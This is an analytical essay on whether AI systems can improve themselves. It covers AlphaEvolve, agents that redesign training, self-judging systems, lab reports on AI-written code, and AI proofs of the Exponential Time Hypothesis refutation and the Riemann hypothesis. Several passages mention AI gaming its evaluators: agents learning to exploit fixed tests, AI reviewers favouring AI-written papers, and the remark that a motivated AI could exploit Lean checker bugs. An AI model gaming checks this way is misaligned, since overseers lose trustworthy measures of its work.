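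However, the additions that agents make to themselves are often useless. The survey by Chen and colleagues cites a benchmark of skills, which are written procedures that an agent can load when needed. Skills written by people raised success rates by 16.2 points, while those written by language models gave no measurable gain.

### AlphaEvolve and the training of its own model

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve improves programs, including some that help train the Gemini models it runs on. The user supplies a starting program and an evaluator to score new versions. Gemini models propose changes to the program, and AlphaEvolve uses the better-scoring versions as starting points for more changes.

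*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers using 48 multiplications. The ordinary method takes 64, and the best previous method for this case, published by Volker Strassen in 1969, takes 49. The system found the new method by making 15 successive changes to a program that searches for such methods. This is good evidence that a search with an exact evaluator can find things that experts have missed.

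Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) gives measurements for the company's own infrastructure:

| What AlphaEvolve changed | Result |
|---|---|
| The rule that assigns jobs to machines in data centres | Recovers 0.7% of Google's computing resources on average |
| A matrix-multiplication routine used to train Gemini | Runs 23% faster, which shortens training by 1% |
| A widely used routine called FlashAttention | Runs up to 32.5% faster |
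| An arithmetic circuit in a Google AI chip | Has fewer unnecessary bits |

A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) described the system as a regular tool for designing the next generation of these chips. The system also took two days to find better rules for managing fast temporary storage, a job that had previously taken people months.

In the training result, an AI system did speed up the production of its successors, but only slightly. Making one routine 23% faster shortened training by only 1%, which implies that the routine took up about 5% of training time, so even an instantaneous version would have saved only 5%. Engelbart's tools had the same problem, because they sped up only part of the work. AlphaEvolve could repeat the process on other routines, though the gains would probably shrink as it used up the best opportunities.

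The faster routine is also like the output of an optimising compiler. It does the same calculation in less time, so Gemini would learn the same things slightly sooner. Cheaper training lets a company build larger models or try more designs, which could lead to new abilities, but AlphaEvolve did not choose those designs in this case.

People also contribute a lot through the evaluator. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) notes that the user typically provides it. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), experts spent many months working out which constraints and scoring rules would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. So even when a search runs without human help, its evaluator can contain a great deal of human knowledge.

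### Agents that redesign a model's training

Shi, He and colleagues (2026), in *A-Evolve-Training*, built a system that changes weights by redesigning how a model is trained. It worked on a Nemotron model from NVIDIA with 30 billion weights, which had already been through its main training. Each round had four steps:

1. Eight agents received identical copies of the model and its training code.
2. One agent ran the code as a baseline, to show how much scores varied by chance. The others tried changes, such as a different mixture of training data.
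3. The agents trained and tested their versions of the model.
4. Another agent studied all the results and rewrote the search instructions for the next round.

Nobody intervened during the four rounds. The system tested models on its own set of reasoning puzzles and submitted the models to a public competition.

| Round | Internal score | Competition score |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
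| 2 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.86 |

The final model scored 0.86 and placed 8th of about 4,000 entries. The best human entry scored 0.87. Because the system used competition scores to guide its search, 0.86 may slightly overstate how well the model would do on new puzzles.

In round 3, the system concluded that its internal test had become misleading. The agents had greatly improved the model's internal score on equation puzzles, its weakest area, but the competition score hardly changed. When they gave those puzzles less weight in training, the internal score on them fell but the competition score did not. The system told the next agents to look for changes that might lower the internal score but raise the competition score.

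Chen and colleagues call this the first observation in practice suggesting that a system can escape the biases of its own evaluator. The result shows that a system can detect a bad measure and act on the discovery. But the system's designers had already given it permanent instructions to treat the competition score as authoritative and to watch for gaps between the two scores. It found the error using an external signal that people had told it to trust, so the result only partly answers the circularity objection.

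The process was also not fully recursive. The newly trained models did none of the research in later rounds. Each round started from the same base model and code, and only the search instructions carried over. Shi and colleagues had first tried a team of specialised agents that built on one another's unfinished work, but unintended differences accumulated along with the intended changes. Recursive self-improvement would need a way to prevent this, because each successor builds on the one before.

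*EvoTrainer* (2026) describes a related system that also revises the diagnostic tools it uses to interpret training runs. The system beat a human-designed training method by 4.39 points on a software task. Chen and colleagues list other programs that change deeper layers, such as EVOM, which searches for network architectures, and POISE, which searches for new algorithms for training language models. Separate systems have now changed every layer from prompts to the learning rule, but a program that finds a better learning rule for some model hasn't necessarily improved itself.

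### Letting the evaluator improve too

A fixed test can stop being useful once an agent has learned to pass it, and some tasks, such as writing a scientific paper, have no automatic test at all. Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026), in *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, therefore let the evaluators improve along with the agents. Their system keeps an archive of programs, each containing agents that do tasks and agents that judge the results. It works in stages:

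1. During a stage, one judge stays fixed and scores all the work.
2. Meanwhile, the system develops rival judges and tests them on a fixed set of cases with known answers, such as proofs that people have graded.
3. At the end of the stage, a rival replaces the current judge only if it does better on those cases.
4. The system deletes scores that depended on the old judge and continues with the new one.

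Let *Q* be a judge's true score on the fixed cases, and suppose every estimate of *Q* is within *η* of the truth. Choosing the judge with the highest estimate then guarantees that

*Q*(new judge) ≥ *Q*(old judge) − 2*η*.

If the estimates are accurate to within one percentage point, a new judge can be at most two points worse than the old one on these fixed cases. The guarantee doesn't cover work unlike these cases.

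On the programming benchmark DeepSWE, the system used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at its low reasoning setting. Its best agent passed 82.1% of tasks that the search did not use, compared with 75.0% for a similar system with fixed evaluators and 68.8% for the model in a simple scaffold. The percentages are all multiples of 1/112, which suggests 112 test runs. If so, the two self-improving systems differed by eight runs, and chance could explain much of that gap.

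On this benchmark, 83% of the accepted code changes affected code that the programming agent and the judge shared, so one change could improve both programming and judgement. The same tools were useful for writing code and for reviewing it, whereas a defender of the circularity objection would expect judgement to lag behind.

The results for tasks without an automatic test are harder to interpret. A panel of four AI reviewers accepted 40.5% of the papers written by the system's best agent, compared with 21.8% for the system with fixed evaluators. But the strictest reviewer accepted 5% of the best agent's papers and the most lenient accepted 86%, and no humans reviewed the papers. The agent got better at satisfying AI reviewers, but its papers may or may not have been better.

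On proofs of Olympiad problems, the best agent averaged 4.33 points out of 7, compared with 4.07 for a human-designed system. This lead disappeared when Iacob and colleagues left their own system's grader out of the panel. The human-designed system earned full marks on 55.0% of attempts, compared with 48.3% for the agent.

The experiment corrected one biased judge, but only after the researchers recognised the bias and designed a reward to counter it. A reviewer from the fixed-evaluator system accepted AI-written papers 1.42 to 1.91 times as often as human-written ones. The researchers collected AI-written papers that an earlier judge had accepted, and rewarded later judges for rejecting them. The resulting judge accepted AI-written and human-written papers at similar rates and still agreed with 80% of the human decisions.

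### Whether later rounds improved faster

The table shows whether each of the main systems sped up as it went on.

| System | What it changes | Evaluator | Later rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Scaffold | Programming tests | Still improving late in the run, but no reported acceleration |
| AlphaEvolve | Programs and chip designs that people choose, including some used in training | Usually a program supplied by the user | No series of successive Gemini models to compare |
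| A-Evolve-Training | Weights, by changing the training recipe | Internal test and competition score | Slower |
| Red Queen Gödel Machine | Scaffold, including the judges | Tests and AI judges, with the judges checked against known answers | Continued after the fixed-evaluator search had levelled off, but no reported acceleration |

The competition score in A-Evolve-Training rose by 0.02 in each of the first two rounds and by 0.01 in each of the next two. Scores can't exceed 1, so equal gains may become harder, and the share of remaining errors that each round removed is a fairer measure. That share was about 10%, 11%, 6% and 7%, which still suggests a slowdown, though the scores are rounded and there were only four rounds.

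The Red Queen system's paper-writing results also show diminishing returns. The system used about 45 million tokens to find an agent with an average acceptance rate of 38.8%, and about 222 million to find one that reached 40.5%.

These results are evidence against the idea that a self-improving scaffold is enough to start an intelligence explosion. They are weaker evidence about a system that could also retrain the model inside it, because in all four cases the language model proposing the changes stayed the same throughout, so the most important part of the system never got better at research.

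### The ranking of evaluators

In their July 2026 survey of 1,250 papers, Chen and colleagues found that self-improvement tended to be stronger when the evaluator was more reliable. They rank evaluators in four levels:

| Level | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Formal verifier | Proof checker | Covers few kinds of task |
| Result of running something | Test suite | A wrong program can pass, and systems eventually learn to exploit a fixed test |
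| Learned judge | Language model that grades answers | Limited by its own ability |
| Internal signal | The model's confidence in its answer | Easiest to exploit |

AlphaEvolve's best results come from the top two levels. For the bottom level, the survey cites a study in which models from three companies criticised and revised their own work for ten rounds with no outside check. The amount of new information in each revision fell by 55%. Adding one verification step in the third round restored progress. This supports the view that a system needs a reliable check, though the check can be built in, as Python is in Absolute Zero.

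Chen and colleagues describe the link between evaluators and improvement as a qualitative pattern, not a measured law. The pattern could partly reflect the tasks themselves, because programming and mathematics have the best evaluators and language models are also unusually good at both. Comparing different evaluators on the same task would be a better test. R-Zero and R-Quest came close to this, since better checks on the questions produced much better results from the same base model.

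The survey also covers only a sample of papers, and its search terms favoured recent and popular topics. The researchers estimate that about 54 of the 379 papers collected in a second round were off topic. One person did all the classification. Three quarters of the papers appeared in 2026, so other researchers have had little time to check them.

The Red Queen system goes somewhat beyond the bounded self-improvement in nearly all the papers because it changes its judges, although the cases used to choose them stay the same. Changing the standard of success matters for new kinds of thought because a system with a perfect evaluator for its current question can still fail to identify a more worthwhile one. The ranking doesn't cover this problem because it compares ways of judging success only after someone has chosen the goal.

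## What AI developers and mathematicians have observed

AI companies say their models write most of the code while staff still make many of the decisions about what to work on, much as in these experiments. In autumn 2026 the companies' unreleased models settled some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. The company reports are mainly evidence about speed, while the mathematical results are more direct evidence of whether an AI system can find ideas that people had not.

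### AI in the development of AI

The Anthropic Institute's 2026 essay on recursive self-improvement, *When AI builds itself*, uses Anthropic's own figures to report that its engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as the average for 2021 to 2025. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports the same increase but measures it from 2024, which is a different claim if output was already changing in those years. The article also reports that Claude, Anthropic's model, writes more than 80% of the company's code, and that one engineer hadn't written a line of code in five months.

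Code is only part of research, though, so these gains have the same limit as Engelbart's tools. If writing code takes half of a project's time, writing it eight times as fast makes the whole project only about 1.8 times as fast. More code also needs more checking. According to HotHardware's *Claude Is Rapidly Building Its Own AI Successor*, some people already see human review as a bottleneck, and Anthropic now has Claude review every proposed change. Claude may miss the same errors as the model that wrote the code.

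Two other results come closer to research. In one, Claude Mythos Preview achieved a 52-fold speed-up on an optimisation task from AI research, according to Winsome Marketing, a marketing firm that summarised the essay. A skilled researcher reaches about fourfold in four to eight hours. The margin is large, but optimising compilers also make programs run faster.

The other result concerns automated alignment researchers, models that do research on making AI systems behave as their developers intend. In April 2026 Claude completed an open-ended safety project in which it proposed hypotheses, ran experiments and revised its approach without human instruction at each step. So a model can carry out the whole cycle of research, at least for some questions. But it could do that with hypotheses any specialist would have listed, so the project provides little evidence about whether models can think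 in new ways.

HotHardware describes the main remaining gap as what Anthropic calls "research taste", the ability to judge which problems are worth solving. The gap may be closing. On one proxy for research taste, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 51%, Opus 4.6 55% and Opus 4.7 59%, a steady rise with no sign of acceleration. Such a proxy probably works best for choices whose results appear soon. It would be hard to build one for research directions that look unpromising for years.

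OpenAI has made similar statements about recursive self-improvement in a report, *Research acceleration*, and an essay by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, both described by the programmer Simon Willison (2026). The report shows coding agents changing the daily work of OpenAI's researchers. Willison explains the term as AI systems helping to train their successors. A model that fixed one bug in a training program would fit this description, even if its successor were no better at fixing bugs. Google DeepMind has reported that AlphaEvolve cut Gemini's training time by 1%.

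All these figures measure familiar kinds of work, such as writing code or making it faster. One example of a new kind of design would be a learning rule that no researcher had thought of and that let a model learn things earlier models couldn't. Faster work could lead to such a design sooner, since a team that can test ten times as many ideas can try stranger ones. But the amount of code a company ships doesn't show whether faster work has led to one.

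### Whether AI research would run short of computing power

A company with unlimited automated researchers would still have to test their ideas, and in AI that usually means training models on expensive chips. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu examined this limit in a 2025 paper, *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* They wanted to know how easily research labour can replace computing power. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. A simple version of the formula that they used is

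research output = (½*K*^ρ + ½*L*^ρ)^(1/ρ), where σ = 1 / (1 − ρ),

*K* is computing power and *L* is research labour. Both start at 1, and the table shows what the formula implies if *L* grows while *K* stays fixed.

| σ | Output if labour grows 100-fold | Output if labour grows without limit |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | About 30 times the original | No limit |
| 0.5 | 1.98 times the original | Never more than twice the original |

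Automated researchers could keep speeding up progress on a fixed stock of chips if σ, the elasticity of substitution between research labor and computing power, is above 1, but if it is below 1, the chips soon limit progress.

Whitfill and Wu used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to estimate σ, which measures how easily computing power can substitute for researchers. Their two models produced opposite results. In one, they counted all the computing power a company uses for research. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay, and the companies bought far more of it per researcher. This pattern suggests that substitution is easy, and the estimate of σ was about 2.6.

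The other model counts how many experiments a company can run at close to the size of the leading models. Suppose a company's computing power grows 100-fold, and the leading models also need 100 times as much to train. The first model counts this as a 100-fold increase, but the second counts no increase because the company can still run only the same number of experiments near that size. Measured this way, experiments became more expensive, yet companies didn't replace them with more researchers, so the estimated substitutability between the two was close to zero.

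The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether small experiments can substitute for large ones. If results from small AI models usually hold for large ones, the first model is more realistic. A decade of data from four companies is little evidence on this question, and none of the companies had nearly as much automated labour as the forecasts assume. Research could also change the answer, because a better theory of how AI models behave as they grow would let a company learn more from small experiments.

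### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

Mathematics needs no experiments of this kind, so it shows more directly what a system can find by thinking. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released hundreds of new proofs. Later that month, OpenAI and Anthropic both refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which computer scientists had relied on for 27 years.

The hypothesis concerns a puzzle called 3-SAT. 许 (2026), in *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设*, describes it as a row of switches and a list of rules. Each rule specifies positions for three switches and is satisfied if at least one of them is in its specified position. The task is to determine whether any setting of the switches satisfies every rule. Ten switches have 1,024 possible settings, and each extra switch doubles that number.

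Cleverer methods avoid trying every setting, but the time they need still grows exponentially. Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999 that this is unavoidable. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains their hypothesis that, for some fixed *c* greater than 0, every method needs at least 2^(*cn*) steps for *n* switches. If *c* were 0.1, every ten extra switches would double the minimum number of steps.

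OpenAI's method takes about

2^(*C* · *n* · log log *n* / √log *n*)

steps, where *C* is a constant, times a factor that grows much more slowly. Dividing the exponent by *n* leaves a quantity that shrinks towards zero as *n* grows, so it eventually falls below any fixed *c*, which refutes the hypothesis. But it shrinks extremely slowly. If *C* is 1 and the logarithms are to base 2, the quantity equals 1 for 65,536 switches, so the method saves nothing over trying every setting. It doesn't fall to 1/2 until there are about 10⁷⁷ switches. The discovery therefore matters for theory much more than for practical computing. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow, who wrote the blog post, adds that it gives nothing new for some other famous problems, such as finding the shortest route through a set of cities.

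Anthropic's paper lists Claude as its only author. According to 新智元's *计算机领域天塌了！两大巨头同日宣布：世纪猜想ETH被证伪* (2026), the paper credits an internal version of Claude with finding the core algorithm without human intervention. But people had defined the puzzle, stated the hypothesis and spent decades looking for better methods. A model trained on the research literature could have drawn on much of that work. It also had a precise target, because the hypothesis makes clear what kind of method would refute it.

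The model had to search where most experts expected to find nothing. Sébastien Bubeck, a researcher at OpenAI, called the result the biggest surprise in 20 years, so the result is a good counterexample to the idea that a model trained on human writing can only repeat what experts believe.

It is less clear whether the method contains a new idea. 许 reports that OpenAI asked the computer scientist Ryan Williams to lead the outside review, and that he recruited Impagliazzo and Paturi. OpenAI did not pay them or ask them to sign a secrecy agreement. Impagliazzo found the first version completely unreadable, so the team prepared a clearer one before the release. Within days, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali posted simpler proofs, and a month later *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) presented an even simpler one. Fortnow recommended starting with O'Donnell's version but gave no opinion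 on whether the central idea was new.

The speed of these simplifications suggests the idea was close to ones experts already had. Two companies' models also found refutations at nearly the same time, which suggests that several systems could have found one by then. The refutation is strong evidence that an AI system can find something very hard to find, but not that it can form a concept that people can't grasp.

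### Where experts saw new ideas

Experts did say what was new in some of the other proofs. One of these proofs concerns how many colours are needed to colour every point of a plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart have the same colour. For nearly 70 years mathematicians knew only that the answer was between 4 and 7. In 2018 Aubrey de Grey raised the minimum to 5 by finding a network of 1,581 points that can't be coloured this way with only four colours. OpenAI's model raised the minimum to 6.

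Gasarch (2026), in *Conjectures that I thought would not be proved in my lifetime....were*, had assumed that the model did this by searching for a larger network. Instead, its proof has two steps:

1. If five colours are enough, then there is also a five-colouring of a better-behaved type, which the proof calls weak measurable.
2. No five-colouring of that type exists.

Mathematicians had studied measurable colourings before, but Gasarch thinks that using the weak kind to prove something about all colourings is new. So the model used a known idea in a new way, after the method of searching for larger networks seemed to have reached its limit.

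The October release also included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimisation problems, even an approximate answer slightly better than a standard method's is extremely hard to find. In *The Mathocalypse*, a post published the next day, the computer scientist Aaronson (2026) quoted his wife, Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards this proof for much of her career. She wrote that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code", a new way of encoding data so that errors can be detected. She called it "some alien craziness" and thought a proof with a more natural code might also exist.

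That was Moshkovitz's first impression of a paper she found impossible to read without AI help, so we shouldn't put too much weight on it. But she knew the existing codes well, and this one matched none of them. This is the best evidence in these results that a model invented a mathematical object unlike those specialists usually use.

In November OpenAI's model proved that the fastest possible method for multiplying two *n* × *n* tables of numbers takes roughly *n*^2.25 steps. For *n* = 10,000 that is about a billion, compared with a trillion for the ordinary method. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, was most surprised that the model could prove that no faster method exists. Such a proof has to rule out methods nobody has thought of, and Aaronson had never expected it to be much easier than proving P ≠ NP, the most famous open problem in computer science.

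Mathematics sometimes offers a better test of novelty than surprise, which is subjective. Some theorems show that a particular technique can't solve a particular problem, as Gasarch (2026) explains in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*. If an AI system solves that problem, its proof must use something else, though it might still combine other known techniques.

Gasarch also jokes that AI is "merely combining known ideas" while most human mathematicians come up with new ones. The joke works because people can describe almost any advance in mathematics as a combination of known ideas. This is strictly true of proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, because each definition builds on earlier ones and ultimately on a small set of built-in notions. A Lean proof that adds no new assumptions therefore can't contain a new primitive concept, so it can't show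 that a system has gained expressive power. Most human mathematics can also be written in Lean, so by this standard hardly any mathematician has gained expressive power either.

### The Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture and the Riemann hypothesis

The Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture is about formulas that take bits as input and always output a number between 0 and 1. Roughly, it states that if such a formula has low degree and its output varies substantially, at least one bit must have a noticeable influence on the output. No single bit has much influence on the average of a million bits, for example, but that average is almost always close to one half when the bits are random, so it varies little.

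This matters for quantum computing because such a formula describes the chance that a quantum algorithm outputs yes. An ordinary computer can look up the most influential bit, then the next, until the answer hardly varies. On most random inputs, it therefore needs at most polynomially more look-ups than the quantum computer. PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) describes how the company, Physical Superintelligence, found a proof using its own research system, which ran copies of a non-public Anthropic model.

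Researchers understood this proof quickly. Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, praises an explanation that four computer scientists had already written. He doesn't know how much of the work the research system did and how much the model did. He also thinks people would very likely have found a proof given some more years. If so, the result shows a large advantage in speed but isn't an example of work that people couldn't do in practice.

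The Riemann hypothesis is a better candidate, because it had been open since 1859. One version states that a simple formula predicts the number of primes up to *n* with an error of at most about √*n* times a slowly growing factor. There are almost 51 million primes up to a billion, and the formula's prediction is about 1,700 too high, while √*n* is about 31,600. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the hypothesis.

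*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a letter in which Alpöge describes what he and Claude each contributed. He had been trying to combine two quite different ideas that appeared together in a simplified setting, and he guided the work to the right counterpart in the real problem. After that, he writes, Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line".

The proof is based on Sergei Stepanov's argument for a simpler analogue of the hypothesis. Stepanov relied on how many times a function is zero at the same point, which has no obvious equivalent for whole numbers. Alpöge and Claude imitated it with theta lifts, which turn one kind of highly symmetric function into another. Alpöge was most astonished by Claude's proposal to chain together about √*X* theta lifts to deal with numbers up to *X*, or about a thousand for numbers up to a million.

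By this account, the proof combines an old argument, recent ideas and a known operation applied on an extraordinary scale. Alpöge's timeline begins with a related result that OpenAI announced on October 6, so an earlier AI discovery also contributed. Häggström (2026), in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*, credits "judicious and patient prompting", which suggests that the human role was substantial. Claude's contribution seems more creative than a routine search, but the case doesn't show what it could have done without a specialist guiding it.

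The proof's length is weaker evidence of a different kind of mind. Claude's explanation is more than 250,000 pages long, and the Lean version has 17.4 million lines. A thousand people each writing 100 lines a day would need 174 days to write the Lean version, so speed and numbers alone could explain the length. Alpöge expects other people to simplify the proof massively. Alessandro Maria Masullo, who worked on a separate 940-page attempt, says the attempt is far from ready. If it succeeds, it would suggest that people could have proved the hypothesis without Claude.

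In October OpenAI's model had proved a weaker statement, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that experts have explained that proof. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, expects that explaining and reconstructing the ideas in the proof of the full hypothesis will take years. A concept that specialists can use only after years of study would still be within human understanding. A part of the proof that specialists could never explain except by pointing to the computer check would be much stronger evidence of qualitative superintelligence.

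### Why mathematics is a special case

A person can know that the steps of a Lean proof are valid without understanding the proof. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that independent mathematicians confirmed the Riemann proof with several checking programs the day after the announcement. A simple program can therefore correctly judge work that no human expert could have read in that time. This is a clear counterexample to the general form of the circularity objection.

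Checking proofs in Lean has two weak points. Aaronson notes that past bugs in Lean allowed proofs of 0 = 1, and that a sufficiently motivated AI could almost certainly exploit the remaining problems. Using several checkers reduces this risk if their faults have different causes. Gasarch worries more about the translation into Lean, because a checker can approve a valid proof of the wrong statement. People still have to confirm that the formal statement means what they think it means, but this is much easier than following the proof. By late November, several AI results had needed retraction, none of which had a Lean certificate.

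Most of the objection about external information also doesn't apply to mathematics, since a system with a checker and enough computing power could in principle have proved these theorems without any. The actual models, however, started with centuries of human mathematics, and people gave them the problems.

Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, thinks the methods behind the Riemann proof should make AI very good at anything with a definite test, including making better AI. He is probably right about parts of the job, such as writing faster code. But a new training method is harder to test than a proof, because it may help a small model and harm a large one, or improve a test score without improving anything else. Each trial also uses computing power. The step from proving theorems to redesigning AI therefore depends on the question on which Whitfill and Wu's two models differ.

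### What the companies leave out

Selective publication can make a system look more reliable than it is, even when every published proof has been checked. According to *Open No More* (Fortnow, 2026), OpenAI's October release contained 722 manuscripts that solved 372 major problems, under 10% of those given to the AI. That implies the AI was given more than 3,700 problems. Without knowing the success rate, readers might have concluded that the model could solve most open problems. For individual results announced since then, such as the Aaronson-Ambainis proof, we usually don't know how many other problems were tried or how many runs failed before the success.

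This matters more for forecasts than for the missing-concepts objection, which a single success could refute. To predict how fast a system could improve itself, we need to know how often it succeeds, what each attempt costs and what people contributed. "Without human intervention" may describe one successful run after researchers had chosen the problem, adjusted the instructions and discarded many other runs. Outsiders can't check this by repeating the work because the models aren't public.

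Publication also lags behind discovery. Aaronson knew about the proof of his conjecture several weeks before the announcement but had to keep it secret. Results about AI design may stay secret for much longer, because a company can win prestige by publishing a theorem but would lose a commercial advantage by publishing a better way to train models. The lack of a published example of an AI system inventing a new kind of architecture is therefore only weak evidence that it hasn't happened.
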